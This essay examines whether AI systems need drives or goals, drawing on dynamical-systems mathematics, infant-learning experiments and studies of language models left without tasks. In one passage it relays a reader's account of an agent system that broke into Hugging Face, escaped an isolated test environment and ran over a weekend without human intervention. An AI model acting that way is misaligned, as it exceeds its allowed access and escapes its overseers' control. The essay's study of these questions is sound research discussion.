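# Whether an AI system needs a drive or goal, and what instability implies about agency

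## The question and the terms it turns on

To ask whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs a drive or a goal is to ask what makes an intelligent system act. Philosophers have long asked the same thing about people. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, took up the question because some of the field's best-known arguments assume a system that already has goals. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that advanced AI would tend to protect itself and gather resources applies to systems with final goals, which are goals a system pursues for their own sake. The argument would not apply to an intelligent system that had no goals.

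Sceptics who ask why an AI would do anything unprompted usually accept that AI will out-reason people, and that it could do great damage if someone asked it for something drastic and it took the request too literally. They point out that an image generator left on a hard disk does not develop projects of its own, and ask why a cleverer program should. A common reply is that nobody builds a superintelligence in order to leave it idle. That is surely true, but it only explains why people would want the machine to act, and does not show that the machine would want anything itself.

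### Two views of what moves an intelligent system

The standing-drive view holds that any activated intelligence acts from some lasting instability or drive. The case for it circulates in fragments, and few of the people who lean this way would sign every line of the following reconstruction:

1. An activated system changes state.
2. Whatever changes state is not at rest.
3. What keeps it from rest is an instability, that is, a state from which small disturbances grow instead of dying out.
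4. An instability that lasts as long as the system runs is a drive.
5. Whatever has a drive is an agent.
6. Therefore every activated intelligence is an agent.

On the observer view, a system could understand the world far better than any human and have no drive of its own. Modelling the world, predicting events and answering questions all turn an input into an output, and they can be described without saying that the system prefers one state of the world to another. Something must start the computation, but a person at a keyboard can do that, and the computation can end once it has produced the answer.

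The two views are not exact opposites. On the standing-drive view, every intelligence needs a drive, so one clear counterexample would refute it. Defenders of the observer view need only show that an intelligence without a drive could exist, though they usually add a stronger claim about the systems people actually build. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Eric Drexler (2025) attributes "responsive agency" to current AI, meaning that it applies intelligence to a task when someone prompts it or gives it a role. He thinks this is the default and remains a workable design at every level of capability. He disputes the claim that every intelligence needs a drive, but allows that some choices, such as training on records of human goal-seeking, can produce systems that behave as if they had goals or even protect themselves, which he calls "contingent agency".

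Drexler describes intelligence and goals as orthogonal, which echoes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis but goes further. According to Bostrom's thesis, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A superintelligence might, for example, care only about counting grains of sand. Someone who accepts this thesis can still think either that a mind could have no final goal at all or that it must have one.

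### Four things called a drive

Both camps can accept a broad definition of a drive as a lasting internal influence that determines whether behaviour continues, stops or changes. People also use the word in at least four narrower senses. A program that plays the board game Go shows how much these senses differ.

The physical cause of a program's activity is a power supply that pushes current through a chip and a clock that steps the chip from one instruction to the next. Every running machine has such a cause. Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, illustrates in Communications of the ACM how little that implies about a machine's goals. When a printer keeps printing blank pages, nobody warns that its software is trying to consume all available resources.

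An algorithm trained the Go program by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to improve some measured quantity, such as the share of games won. That quantity is the training objective. It is part of the training process, and the finished program need not pursue it or even represent it. Drexler points out, for example, that training a system to win a game is not training it to want to play often, or to play at all.

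During a game, the program picks moves by whether they lead towards a won position, and when the opponent blocks one route it finds another. This is a preference among outcomes, though it does not imply that the program minds losing. Such a preference is close to what "goal" means in the dispute, which is an outcome that a system organises its behaviour towards and would still bring about by other means if circumstances changed.

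Minding would take a felt want, such as thirst. Hill's essay is about something similar, volition, which she defines as whatever yields a goal. She looks for it in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which consists of symbols, states, a table of transitions and a tape to write on. Writing a goal into such a machine is easy, but Hill finds no place for volition. If it is data on the tape, its origin still has to be explained; if it is one of the states, something must explain why the machine has that state; and a random flip of a bit would not be an act of will. She ends by asking what it is about wanting that eludes computation. It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this, since the same search through a neuron-by-neuron description of a brain would probably fail too.

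*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) offers one candidate for the missing ingredient.

The essay ties sophisticated agency to mortal computation, meaning computation inseparable from a particular body that can perish. If that is right, an ordinary digital program has no genuine motivation, however well it plays. The essay also denies that agency is essentially a drive for self-preservation whatever the circumstances, at least on a narrow notion of "self", so even a system with real feelings would not automatically have the drive that people fear most.

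Much of the argument about AI danger does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings. The 2025 blog post *Computers Don't Want* is a critical response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity.

The post reports the view that AI has no wants of its own, but that people can reason about an advanced system as though it did. The objection that computers do not really want anything does not refute the second claim, which is about how the system behaves rather than whether it feels wants.

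One established use of "drive" fits none of these four. EA Forum's *Basic AI drive*, a short reference entry, follows Steve Omohundro and defines one as a tendency that virtually any AI system would have by default unless its designers counteract it. Calling something a drive in this sense predicts what systems will do, whatever mechanism produces the behavior.

### Where the argument slides

The argument from lasting instability to agency depends on using "drive" in two senses. Inferring a drive from the instability is plausible if "drive" means a physical cause that keeps the system active, but inferring an agent from a drive is plausible only if the word means a preference among outcomes.

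If "drive" means a physical cause of activity throughout the argument, then rivers, candle flames and the printer with its blank pages are agents. Every activated intelligence is an agent too, but in a sense that gives no reason to expect any of them to resist a shutdown. If "drive" instead means a preference among outcomes, someone has to show that every lasting instability is a preference, and the candle flame is evidence against that. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) makes a similar point about a grain of sand tossed about by a current. The grain's path may resemble that of a sponge larva looking for a place to settle on a reef, but only the larva uses its own resources and what it detects around it to accomplish something.

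*A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a machine, whose goal a designer assigns, with a self-maintaining system, such as a living thing, whose most primitive goal of remaining viable comes from its own organisation. But on the paper's account, having this goal is not enough for agency in the strong sense, which also requires a system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of what has not yet happened.

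*There is only one goal or drive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related argument about survival. It argues that self-perpetuation is the final goal of living things, and must be the final goal of AI too, because whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear. The post concedes that this premise is a tautology. The premise also describes only which things remain, and a thing can last without having any preference for lasting, as granite does.

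The case for a standing drive is stronger when it rests on choice rather than physics. *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Folly*, a notebook entry from 1995, argues that a mind with limited knowledge and time must select what to notice and what to do, that selection implies "needs, wants, drives", and that this will be true of artificial minds too. John Clark, replying to Drexler on a mailing list, argues that an AI without at least temporary goals could not do anything, because it does one thing rather than another either for a reason or for no reason, and a choice made for no reason is random. This argument resembles David Hume's claim that reason alone never moves anyone to act.

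Clark's dilemma depends on what counts as a reason. When someone enters 2 + 2 in a pocket calculator, the answer isn't random, but the reason it shows 4 is a cause in its wiring, not an outcome it favours. The argument from limited resources is harder to dismiss, since a system that cannot compute everything needs some way to rank what to compute next. But it takes further argument to show that a system that ranks computations also ranks states of the world.

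Defenders of the observer view can also shift between meanings. In the discussion under *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant remarks that he can devise plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply is that this changes the subject, because the question was whether a system can do such things without wanting anything at all. A planner who does not want to destroy the world may well want other things.

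### Agency in three parts

To avoid these confusions, an account of agency has to make clear which kind of drive it involves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers an account as part of its case for "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. The paper divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the things a system can do to the world; according to the paper, a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent that person is. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment, that is, to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal.

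The qualification "all else being equal" separates a leaning towards an outcome from a response to evidence. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They do not count a picture classifier trained by ordinary likelihood, but they do see a preference in one whose training counts one class double. Suppose that, among pictures a classifier cannot tell apart, a fraction q show cats. Likelihood training penalises the classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, and the average penalty is lowest when its stated probability of a cat, p, equals q. If every cat picture counts double, the lowest point moves to p = 2q/(1 + q). When half the pictures show cats, the classifier now puts the chance of a cat at two thirds, and the extra sixth comes from the weighting rather than from anything in the pictures.

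That is a very minimal preference. The lopsided classifier leans towards reporting cats but has no way to make cats appear, so the account must treat the means of acting as a separate component. Bengio and colleagues hold that the dangers they describe require all three components, and that removing any one would address most of the risk of losing control.

Being switched on is not one of the three. A system can run without preferring any outcome, or have strong preferences and stay off until someone starts it. A goal can also come from outside the system. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, as when a passenger gives a driverless car its destination and the car works out the sub-goals. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale for an AI system's purpose, from purely reactive behaviour to self-directed agency that arises within the system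 and persists across contexts. The sceptic who asks why an AI would act unasked is thinking of the top of that scale, but a system can meet Bengio and colleagues' definition at a much lower level.

### What happens when a language model runs

The standing-drive argument begins with an activated system, a term that needs careful definition for a language model. The model itself is a large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing while it sits on a disk. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterward in ordinary use.

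To use the model, a computer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through the network once. Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before it, and the last layer produces a score z_i for every token i in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is then exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. A small program picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities. The pass ends after a fixed number of layers and does not change the weights.

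One token is seldom a full answer, so an outer loop adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop repeats until the model produces an end-of-answer marker or the text reaches a length limit. Each pass starts with the text so far and stored intermediate results that save the computer from processing the earlier text again.

The harness is the software around this loop that starts the model, gives it tasks and tools, and controls when it stops. In a chat product the harness waits for a message, while in an agent product it supplies a task and tools such as a web browser. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Bengio and colleagues warn that the same arrangement could turn a system built only to answer questions into an agent. Outside software would repeatedly ask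 the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer and feed back the result.

A language model keeps going mostly because an ordinary program, called a harness, runs it in a loop. Whether a system acts without being asked is therefore a poor test of whether it has preferences. A programmer can set the harness to start the model at six every morning, and the system will then act without a request even though the model's weights haven't changed. Inactivity is a poor test for the same reason. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry writes that language models will "just sit there" if nobody asks them anything, and he quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan to the same effect about a future superintelligence. That is true of a model that no harness has called, but a person under anaesthetic is inactive too and still has preferences on waking. What a system's behaviour favours while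 it runs is better evidence of its preferences than whether it starts on its own.

Some of Boudry's readers objected that agents now pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this time is growing. They pointed to a recent incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In one reader's account, the system escaped an isolated test environment and carried on over a weekend without human intervention. The same reader thinks such a system could cause this kind of trouble without malice, just by being very good at optimising whatever path it is on. On that account, the system was already running when the trouble began, so people would not be protected by the fact that idle models stay idle.

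A preference in such a system could be in the model's weights or in the text it is given. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but developers typically make it so by training it further on instructions and human feedback. Even without that training, they say, a harness can supply a goal in the text at every step. One participant in the LessWrong discussion grants that the language models of the time did not seem to have preferences that were coherent over time unless a prompt or a harness tried to give them some. The location matters in practice because deleting the task from the text removes a preference that existed only there, while a preference in the weights would reappear under the next harness.

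## What instability in a dynamic system explains

According to the standing-drive argument, every activated system has an instability that keeps it from rest, and an instability that lasts as long as the system runs is a drive. "Instability" has an exact mathematical meaning, so anyone can check both claims against systems simple enough to solve on paper.

A dynamic system is anything whose present state determines how it will change next, perhaps with some randomness. The *state* is the set of numbers that describe the system's condition, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. A *fixed point* is a state that the system stays in unless disturbed. It is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that the system moves toward from a range of starting points. A stable fixed point is the simplest example. A *limit cycle* is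 a closed loop of states that the system repeats. If the system returns to the loop after a small disturbance, the limit cycle is stable and is also an attractor. A heartbeat works roughly like this.

### A worked example

Suppose a single number x describes the system, and x changes according to

dx/dt = x − x³

The left side is the rate at which x changes over time. The right side equals x(1 − x)(1 + x), which is zero at −1, 0 and +1, so these are the three fixed points.

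The cubed term is tiny when x is close to 0 (if x is 0.01, x³ is a millionth), so the equation is nearly dx/dt = x. Its solution is x(t) = x₀e^t, where x₀ is the starting value. A nudge of 0.001 grows to about 0.1 in 4.6 units of time, when e^t = 100. Then the cubed term begins to matter and the growth slows. The system passes 0.9 at about t = 7.6 and 0.99 at about t = 8.9, then approaches 1 slowly.

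Near +1, x can be written as 1 + u, where u is a small disturbance. Multiplying out the right side gives −2u − 3u² − u³, so for small u the equation is nearly du/dt = −2u and the disturbance shrinks as e^(−2t). At that rate, a disturbance of 0.1 falls below 0.002 within two units of time. The same holds at −1 by symmetry, so both points are stable, while 0 is unstable.

The sign of the first nudge determines where the system ends. It goes to +1 from +0.001 and to −1 from −0.001. The size of the nudge hardly matters, since a nudge a thousand times smaller only delays the departure by about 6.9 units of time.

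The instability at 0 explains only why the system leaves 0. The system stops at +1 because +1 is stable and the nudge was positive. Neither explanation involves a preference for +1. A system that has landed at −1 stays there, and a system moving toward +1 will press against a wall placed at 0.5 and go no further.

Someone might object that the system does have a goal, which is to make V = x⁴/4 − x²/2 small. Picture V as the height of a landscape with a hump at x = 0 and a valley on each side. Under the equation, x only moves downhill, so V falls for as long as x keeps moving.

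One problem with this is that any equation that gives the rate of change of a single number as a function of that number has such a landscape, so cooling coffee would have a goal too. The system is also very poor at minimising. If we add a constant 0.1 to the right side, the valley near +1 becomes deeper than the one near −1, but a system in the shallower valley stays there because it would have to go uphill first to reach the deeper one. By contrast, even a mediocre chess program will give up a pawn now for a better position later.

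### Moving without instability

Not everything that keeps a system from rest is an instability. If x starts at 2 in the worked example, it falls toward +1, and the unstable point at 0 plays no part. The equation dx/dt = −x has only one fixed point, a stable one at 0, yet the system moves from every other starting value. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature roughly follows this equation.

Lasting motion doesn't require a lasting instability either. This matters because a defender could object that the coffee soon reaches room temperature and stops, whereas an intelligence keeps going. For example, a point can move in a plane so that its distance r from the centre obeys dr/dt = r − r³ while it turns at a steady rate. The centre is unstable, so a point near it spirals outward, approaches a stable limit cycle at r = 1, and keeps circling. The instability explains the spiral, but a point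 that starts on the circle also keeps circling, and small disturbances to its distance from the centre die out.

Everyday cases show that instability and goals can each occur without the other. A pencil balanced on its tip is very unstable. The further it leans, the harder gravity pulls it over, and for a pencil of ordinary length the lean doubles about every 0.08 seconds. A draught or a tremor determines which way it falls. The pencil is active as it falls, but nobody thinks it has a goal.

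A thermostat is a stock example of the simplest thing that might have a goal, and it works by stability. In an idealised version, the room's temperature T obeys dT/dt = −k(T − T*), where T* is the setting and k is a positive number that measures how strongly the heating responds. If someone opens a window for a minute, the gap between T and T* shrinks as e^(−kt) once the window is shut. (A real thermostat that switches a boiler on and off makes the temperature cycle within a narrow band.) If T* were an unstable fixed point, the room would grow ever hotter or colder, and the thermostat would be broken. Ashby's homeostat, a machine from the 1940s, went further by changing its own settings until it became stable. Stability doesn't amount to a goal, since a marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable and has no goal. But anyone looking for something goal-like in simple machinery would do better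 with the thermostat than with the pencil.

### Patterns that need a supply of energy

People who say that a living or thinking thing is never at rest may be thinking of a flame or a whirlpool rather than a pencil. A flame or whirlpool keeps its shape while matter and energy flow through it. Convection is the standard laboratory example.

Heat a thin layer of liquid from below. As long as the bottom is only slightly warmer than the top, the liquid stays still and conducts the heat upward. Past a certain temperature difference, the still state becomes unstable. A blob of warm liquid that happens to rise finds itself among cooler, denser liquid and keeps rising, and soon the whole layer turns over in regular rolls or cells. Near the threshold a slightly more general version of the worked equation describes the strength of a roll:

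dx/dt = μx − x³

Here x is the speed of the roll, its sign gives the direction of turning, and μ measures how far the heating exceeds the threshold. When μ is negative, the only fixed point is 0, and it is stable. When μ is positive, 0 is unstable and there are two stable states, at +√μ and −√μ. Mathematicians call a qualitative change like this, at a critical value of a parameter, a *bifurcation*. Just below the threshold, disturbances still die out, but very slowly, so they pile up and the system fluctuates more than usual. Physicists take these larger fluctuations as a warning that a change is near.

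The rolls themselves are stable. They form again after gentle stirring, but fade when the heat is turned off. The chemist Ilya Prigogine called such patterns dissipative structures because they exist only as long as energy flows through them and dissipates. The standing-drive argument blurs the difference between being unstable and needing power. Above the threshold, the still liquid is unstable, whereas the rolls are stable but need power. Needing power also doesn't make a pattern seek it. The rolls weaken when the heat drops, but they do nothing to restore it.

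Like the rolls, a running computer stops when its power stops. But a typical memory circuit holds each bit in one of two stable states with an unstable state between them, much as −1 and +1 lie on either side of 0. Engineers want this arrangement because electrical noise dies out instead of flipping the bit. The unstable state matters only while the bit is switching. The hardware therefore relies on stable states, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that an activated system runs on a lasting instability.

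### Kicking babies and the role of feedback

A kicking baby seems to be an agent in a way that a roll of warm liquid is not. In *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency* (2016), the neuroscientist Kelso tries to explain the baby's agency with the same mathematics that describes the liquid. He defines agency as action towards an end. He accepts that patterns like convection can look purposeful, but writes that self-organising systems are "not organized around goals". He asks how goals could arise from such systems, and looks for the answer in an experiment that the psychologist Carolyn Rovee and her colleagues devised to study learning.

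Rovee tied ribbons from the ankles of babies three or four months old to mobiles above their cots, so that each kick moved the mobile. Within a few minutes these babies were kicking three or four times as often as babies who saw and heard a mobile they did not control. Kelso takes this change to be a bifurcation. In his account, the baby at first kicks spontaneously. The kicks move the mobile, the moving mobile excites the baby into kicking harder, and at a critical point the baby discovers that it is causing the movement.

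In the model that Kelso built with his colleague Armin Fuchs, the leg is a limit cycle and the mobile is a swinging object that comes to rest if nothing drives it. A third equation links the two:

dδ/dt = ay² − kδ

Here δ is the force that drives the leg, y is the movement of the mobile, a measures how strongly the baby responds to what it sees, hears and feels, and k is the rate at which the excitement fades. When a is small, δ stays small and the baby kicks at its ordinary rate. Above a critical value of a, an increase in δ makes the baby kick faster, which increases y, which increases δ further. The growth levels off when the kicking rate is close to the rate at which the mobile swings most freely. If the ribbon is untied, y falls to zero and δ decays as e^(−kt).

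The baby's behaviour involves more than instability because its feedback loop includes an effect on something else. The falling pencil also has a kind of positive feedback, since it falls faster the further it leans, but that loop involves only the pencil and gravity. If the ribbon is cut, the baby's later behaviour changes, so what the baby does depends on what its actions achieve. Anything that pursues a goal flexibly needs some dependence of this kind.

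Instability is not enough by itself, however. When a microphone is in front of its own loudspeaker and the volume passes a critical setting, the system begins to howl, and the howl grows until the amplifier reaches its limit. Like the loop between the baby and the mobile, this loop runs through the surroundings and has a threshold and a ceiling. The baby also finds the mobile's motion attractive. Kelso's model represents an alert infant's response to such a mobile with the parameter a, so it assumes from the start that the mobile matters to the baby. Kelso could answer that "mattering" is just a strong coupling between movement and response, but then the mobile matters to the baby only in the sense that the howl matters to the amplifier.

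Kelso thinks a robot that implemented the equations would still lack agency, because agency depends on being alive and having first-person experience. These requirements are debatable, but they mean his theory does not support the claim that every activated intelligence is an agent.

He also complained that nobody had measured how the mobile moved. Sloan, Jones and Kelso measured this in *Meaning from movement and stillness* (2023), using cameras that tracked the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months, and the mobile, a hundred times a second. In the first of four phases, the mobile hung still. In the second, the experimenter set it moving regardless of what the baby did. In the third, ribbons connected one foot to a sensor that controlled a motor, so bigger and more forceful leg movements spun the mobile faster. For the fourth, the experimenter removed the ribbons. The third phase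 lasted up to six minutes and the others two minutes each.

When the experimenter moved the mobile, the babies moved their feet 34% less than before, so the sight of it moving did not simply stimulate kicking. The connected foot travelled an average of 6.42 metres in the first minute with the ribbons on, and 10.12 metres in each baby's most active minute. Choosing the most active minute inflates the second figure, but the rise was probably real, because the foot travelled 10.30 metres a minute over the last phase, with the ribbons off. The correlation between the connected foot and the mobile rose from 0.24 when the experimenter controlled the mobile to 0.73 when the foot did, but much of that increase was to be expected because the ribbon made the mobile move with the foot.

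The evidence for a sudden discovery is mixed. Among babies whose activity reached at least 150% of the baseline, Sloan and colleagues looked for the moment when each baby's rate of movement rose fastest. These babies fell into three clusters. Infant 104 nearly doubled his rate about 95 seconds after the ribbons went on, but infant 120 was still speeding up gradually six minutes in. Fluctuations should also grow just before a textbook bifurcation. Infant 104's fluctuations shrank as the change approached, which the researchers interpret as growing certainty, while some of the other babies' fluctuations grew. If shrinking and growing fluctuations both fit the theory, neither is strong evidence for it. The researchers appropriately claim only that agency *can* emerge through a bifurcation.

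They put more weight on the last phase, in which the babies kept moving vigorously although the mobile no longer responded. They interpret this as the babies expecting a response and trying to restore the lost connection. But the Kelso-Fuchs model also produces some persistence, because δ takes time to decay, and nothing in the model represents an expectation. Learned behaviour also generally continues for a while after the reward stops.

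A better sign of agency, I think one can fairly say, is how the babies moved while connected.

The babies moved in bouts with a median length of 3.2 seconds, separated by pauses of 2.3 seconds. This rhythm lets a baby compare what happens when it moves with what happens when it keeps still. A howling amplifier makes no such comparison. Sloan and colleagues attribute the rhythm to "an intrinsic drive to explore" held in check by a tendency to freeze when something new happens, so their explanation assumes a drive. The experiments may show how a creature that already explores and takes an interest in things gains control over one of them, but they don't explain where the exploring and the interest come from. *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* (Fujihira and Taga, 2023) models the same experiment and also begins with spontaneous movement.

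### A language model in a loop

A language model that keeps receiving its own output is also a dynamic system, and its state is the text so far. Because the text keeps growing, the state never repeats, so researchers track a summary of it, such as the topic or style.

Such loops can settle down. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that a model which paraphrases a text, and then keeps paraphrasing its own output, ends up alternating between two versions. This is a two-state limit cycle, and it would be odd to say that the model wanted to alternate. The paper also cites work by Tacheny in which the wording of the instruction strongly influenced whether a loop settled down or wandered.

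In their own experiment, Ko and Geiping had two copies of the same model debate one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that captures its meaning and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. The conversations started close together and then separated, as each model's replies moved toward their own region. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs of selected models returned to similar regions.

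One of their statistics is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the first model's replies. The researchers treat any value above one as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two sets of points always equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore can't fall below one, and two equally spread sets with the same centre would score two. Three of the eight models score between 2 and 2.4, and four score below 2. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence that each model has its own habits of conversation. However, the researchers chose the topics, so the debates don't show what a model does without a task.

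The best-known result from models without a task comes from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without particular instructions, their conversation drifted to the nature of consciousness, then to effusive gratitude, and then to spiritual themes, emoji and near silence. Ko and Geiping report that more than 90% of the conversations went this way. In an interview in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who ran such conversations recalls being startled that basically all of them followed the same course. According to a passage of the card reprinted in Nautilus, the end point was an "unexpected attractor state" that nobody had intentionally trained the model to reach.

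A result in the system card counts against the idea that Claude has a drive toward bliss. When the models could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns on average. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before any spiritual exploration. A system driven toward the blissful state would probably have continued until it got there. The longer conversations got there because the harness kept prompting the models for another turn.

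*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes that small biases accumulate as a model's output becomes its next input. The essay compares this to a game of Chinese whispers with AI-generated pictures, in which a slight bias in each copy eventually produces a caricature. On this account, training creates the initial bias and sets its direction, and feeding the output back in makes it grow. The growth follows the same arithmetic as movement away from the unstable point at 0. In a hypothetical case where each reply is 10% warmer and more philosophical than the last, the bias about doubles after seven turns and is 17 times its original size after 30.

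If training supplies the direction, different training should lead to different end points, and it does. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an independent summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a repeat of the experiment with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For Opus 4.6 it was performativity (about 46%), and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%). According to *Section 7* of the same summary, Mythos Preview most often talked about uncertainty, and 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops of commentary on themselves, with no bliss and no collapse into emoji. The 35% for Opus 4 is hard to compare with the earlier 90%, because one is a count of main topics and the other is a count of conversations that followed a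 sequence of stages. But the set-up was the same for all seven models, so the differences among them must come largely from the models.

### Agents with tools and no task

Conversation is a narrow test because the model can only talk. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six leading models a memory that lasted across cycles and a way to message a human operator. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and what it wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next.

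Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project. One agent running on OpenAI's o3 read up on ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which ants leave a repellent as well as an attractant, wrote code for it, and then looked for bugs. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One using Google's Gemini predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and revised the experiment. In the remaining seven, the agent philosophised about its own nature. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 followed the project pattern, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 followed the philosophical one, while Grok 4 produced one run of each kind.

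This looks like the strongest evidence so far for a standing drive, as nobody asked for an ant algorithm, but the instructions encouraged the agent to explore. They described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that "you must proactively choose what to explore". The harness restarted the agent every time it finished, so it could not stay idle. The operator sometimes steered it as well, for instance by telling the Gemini agent that the point was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it.

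The consistency of some models is also less striking than it seems, because Szeider ran all six with very little randomness in the choice of words, which makes repeated runs more alike. Low randomness can't fully explain the consistency, since Grok 4 ran with the randomness set to zero and was the most varied of the six. Szeider attributes the patterns to the models' training on human writing.

The agents' descriptions of themselves don't settle whether they have a drive. The Gemini agent reported feeling "a strong internal pull" to consult its notes before acting, which sounds like one. But when Szeider had each model rate how much experience lay behind each of the 18 histories, including those produced by other models, the same history could score anywhere from 1 to 9 on a ten-point scale depending on the rater. None of the agents asked for greater capabilities or tried to outlast its session,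 though they could have asked the operator for both. This is some evidence against a built-in urge to survive or expand, but it comes from only 18 short runs.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) describes a larger experiment with blander instructions. Ten models, most of them small or older, were given folders of realistic public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing tables or a city's budget proposals. The folders contained problems that an attentive employee would notice, such as gaps in the data and reviews awaiting a decision. The models could read and write files, run code, and finish at any point within a 50-turn limit. In three of the four conditions, the instruction was open-ended, for example "Do what you want."

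The agent read the records in 96.9% of these open-ended runs, but it produced a document or set itself a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3% of runs, it reached the limit without writing any file. The models were able to do more, since 86.0% of runs produced something when the instruction was to write a short summary of the files. That one-sentence instruction made far more difference than the problems visible in the folders, as one would expect if the goal came mainly from the text. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask anyone for one, which may explain some of the inactivity.

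Curiosity seems a poor explanation for the agents' behavior, even though they spent 84.1% of their turns exploring. They spent 27.3% of all turns rereading files, in folders where nothing changed unless the agent changed it, and only 7.9% reading the records for the first time. A curious agent would be unlikely to spend its turns this way, but a system that continues a text full of file-reading with more file-reading would. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a similar habit in agents that carry on from contextual cues when the task description is unusable, even after acknowledging that something is missing. It distinguishes this "coherent continuation" from goal-directed action.

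The memory a harness provides can also produce recurring behaviour. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent free to choose its own tasks sometimes failed to record that it had completed one, and then set itself the same task on the next run. The repetition was caused by a missing line in a file, though an observer who saw only the behaviour might take it for a fixation. The agent chose more varied tasks once the researchers encouraged it to record each task with its outcome.

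These experiments give the standing-drive view some support. The models differ from one another in lasting ways, and the differences are in their weights. GPT-5's leaning toward projects is a drive in a broad sense that both camps can accept, and a running model always has some leanings. But a leaning in how a model continues a text need not be a preference about how the world turns out. These leanings also vary with training, which they would not do if intelligence itself required them.

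Claude Sonnet 4 appears in three of the experiments, and it is hard to name a single want that would produce its behavior in all three. In conversation with a copy of itself, it mostly talked about consciousness. Under Szeider's instructions to explore, with no way to stop, it compiled a vocabulary for its supposed experiences in one run and ran experiments on itself in the other two. In Kozachek and Srivastava's folders, where it could stop at any time, it typically read each file once, sometimes wrote a summary, and stopped.

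## How to tell a goal from mere movement

A system can behave consistently without any clear goal, as the agents that kept rereading the same files did. An influential early test for a goal comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that purposeful behaviour depends on negative feedback. A system with negative feedback uses the gap between its present state and some final state to correct what it does next. A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship works this way, but a clock doesn't, because its ticking isn't directed at any final state.

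Defining purpose as negative feedback let engineers talk about purpose without assuming a mind. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, so either the marble has a purpose or negative feedback is not enough for purpose. One could answer that the marble doesn't measure anything, but that answer requires a definition of measuring.

### Small targets and wide basins

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so if disturbed on the way. The marble meets this definition but ranks low on his scale of optimizing systems.

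One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess x, works out the slope of (x² − 2)² at that point, takes a small step downhill and repeats. If someone overwrites x with 5 while the program is running, it still ends at √2, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Overwriting x with −5 sends the program to −√2, much as the sign of the first nudge chose between +1 and −1 in the worked equation, and with 100 the steps overshoot further each time, so Flint isn't quite right that any number will do. The program still fits his definition, since he allows every basin to have an edge.

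A ball in a valley is an optimizing system too, but a weak one. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, which makes the system with the robot more robust. By *robustness*, Flint means how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. He also considers *retargetability*, which is whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill, but no comparably small change to the ball or the valley would do so. A tree is somewhere in between, since changing the shape it grows into would mean editing the DNA in all of its cells. A satellite isn't an optimizing system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit and it never returns to the old one.

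In a review published below the essay, the reviewer points out that Flint's definition essentially describes an attractor, and that an agent must also learn. An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argues that if we leave learning out, the risks of "optimization" would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different remedies from those for AI.

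### Bottle caps and livers

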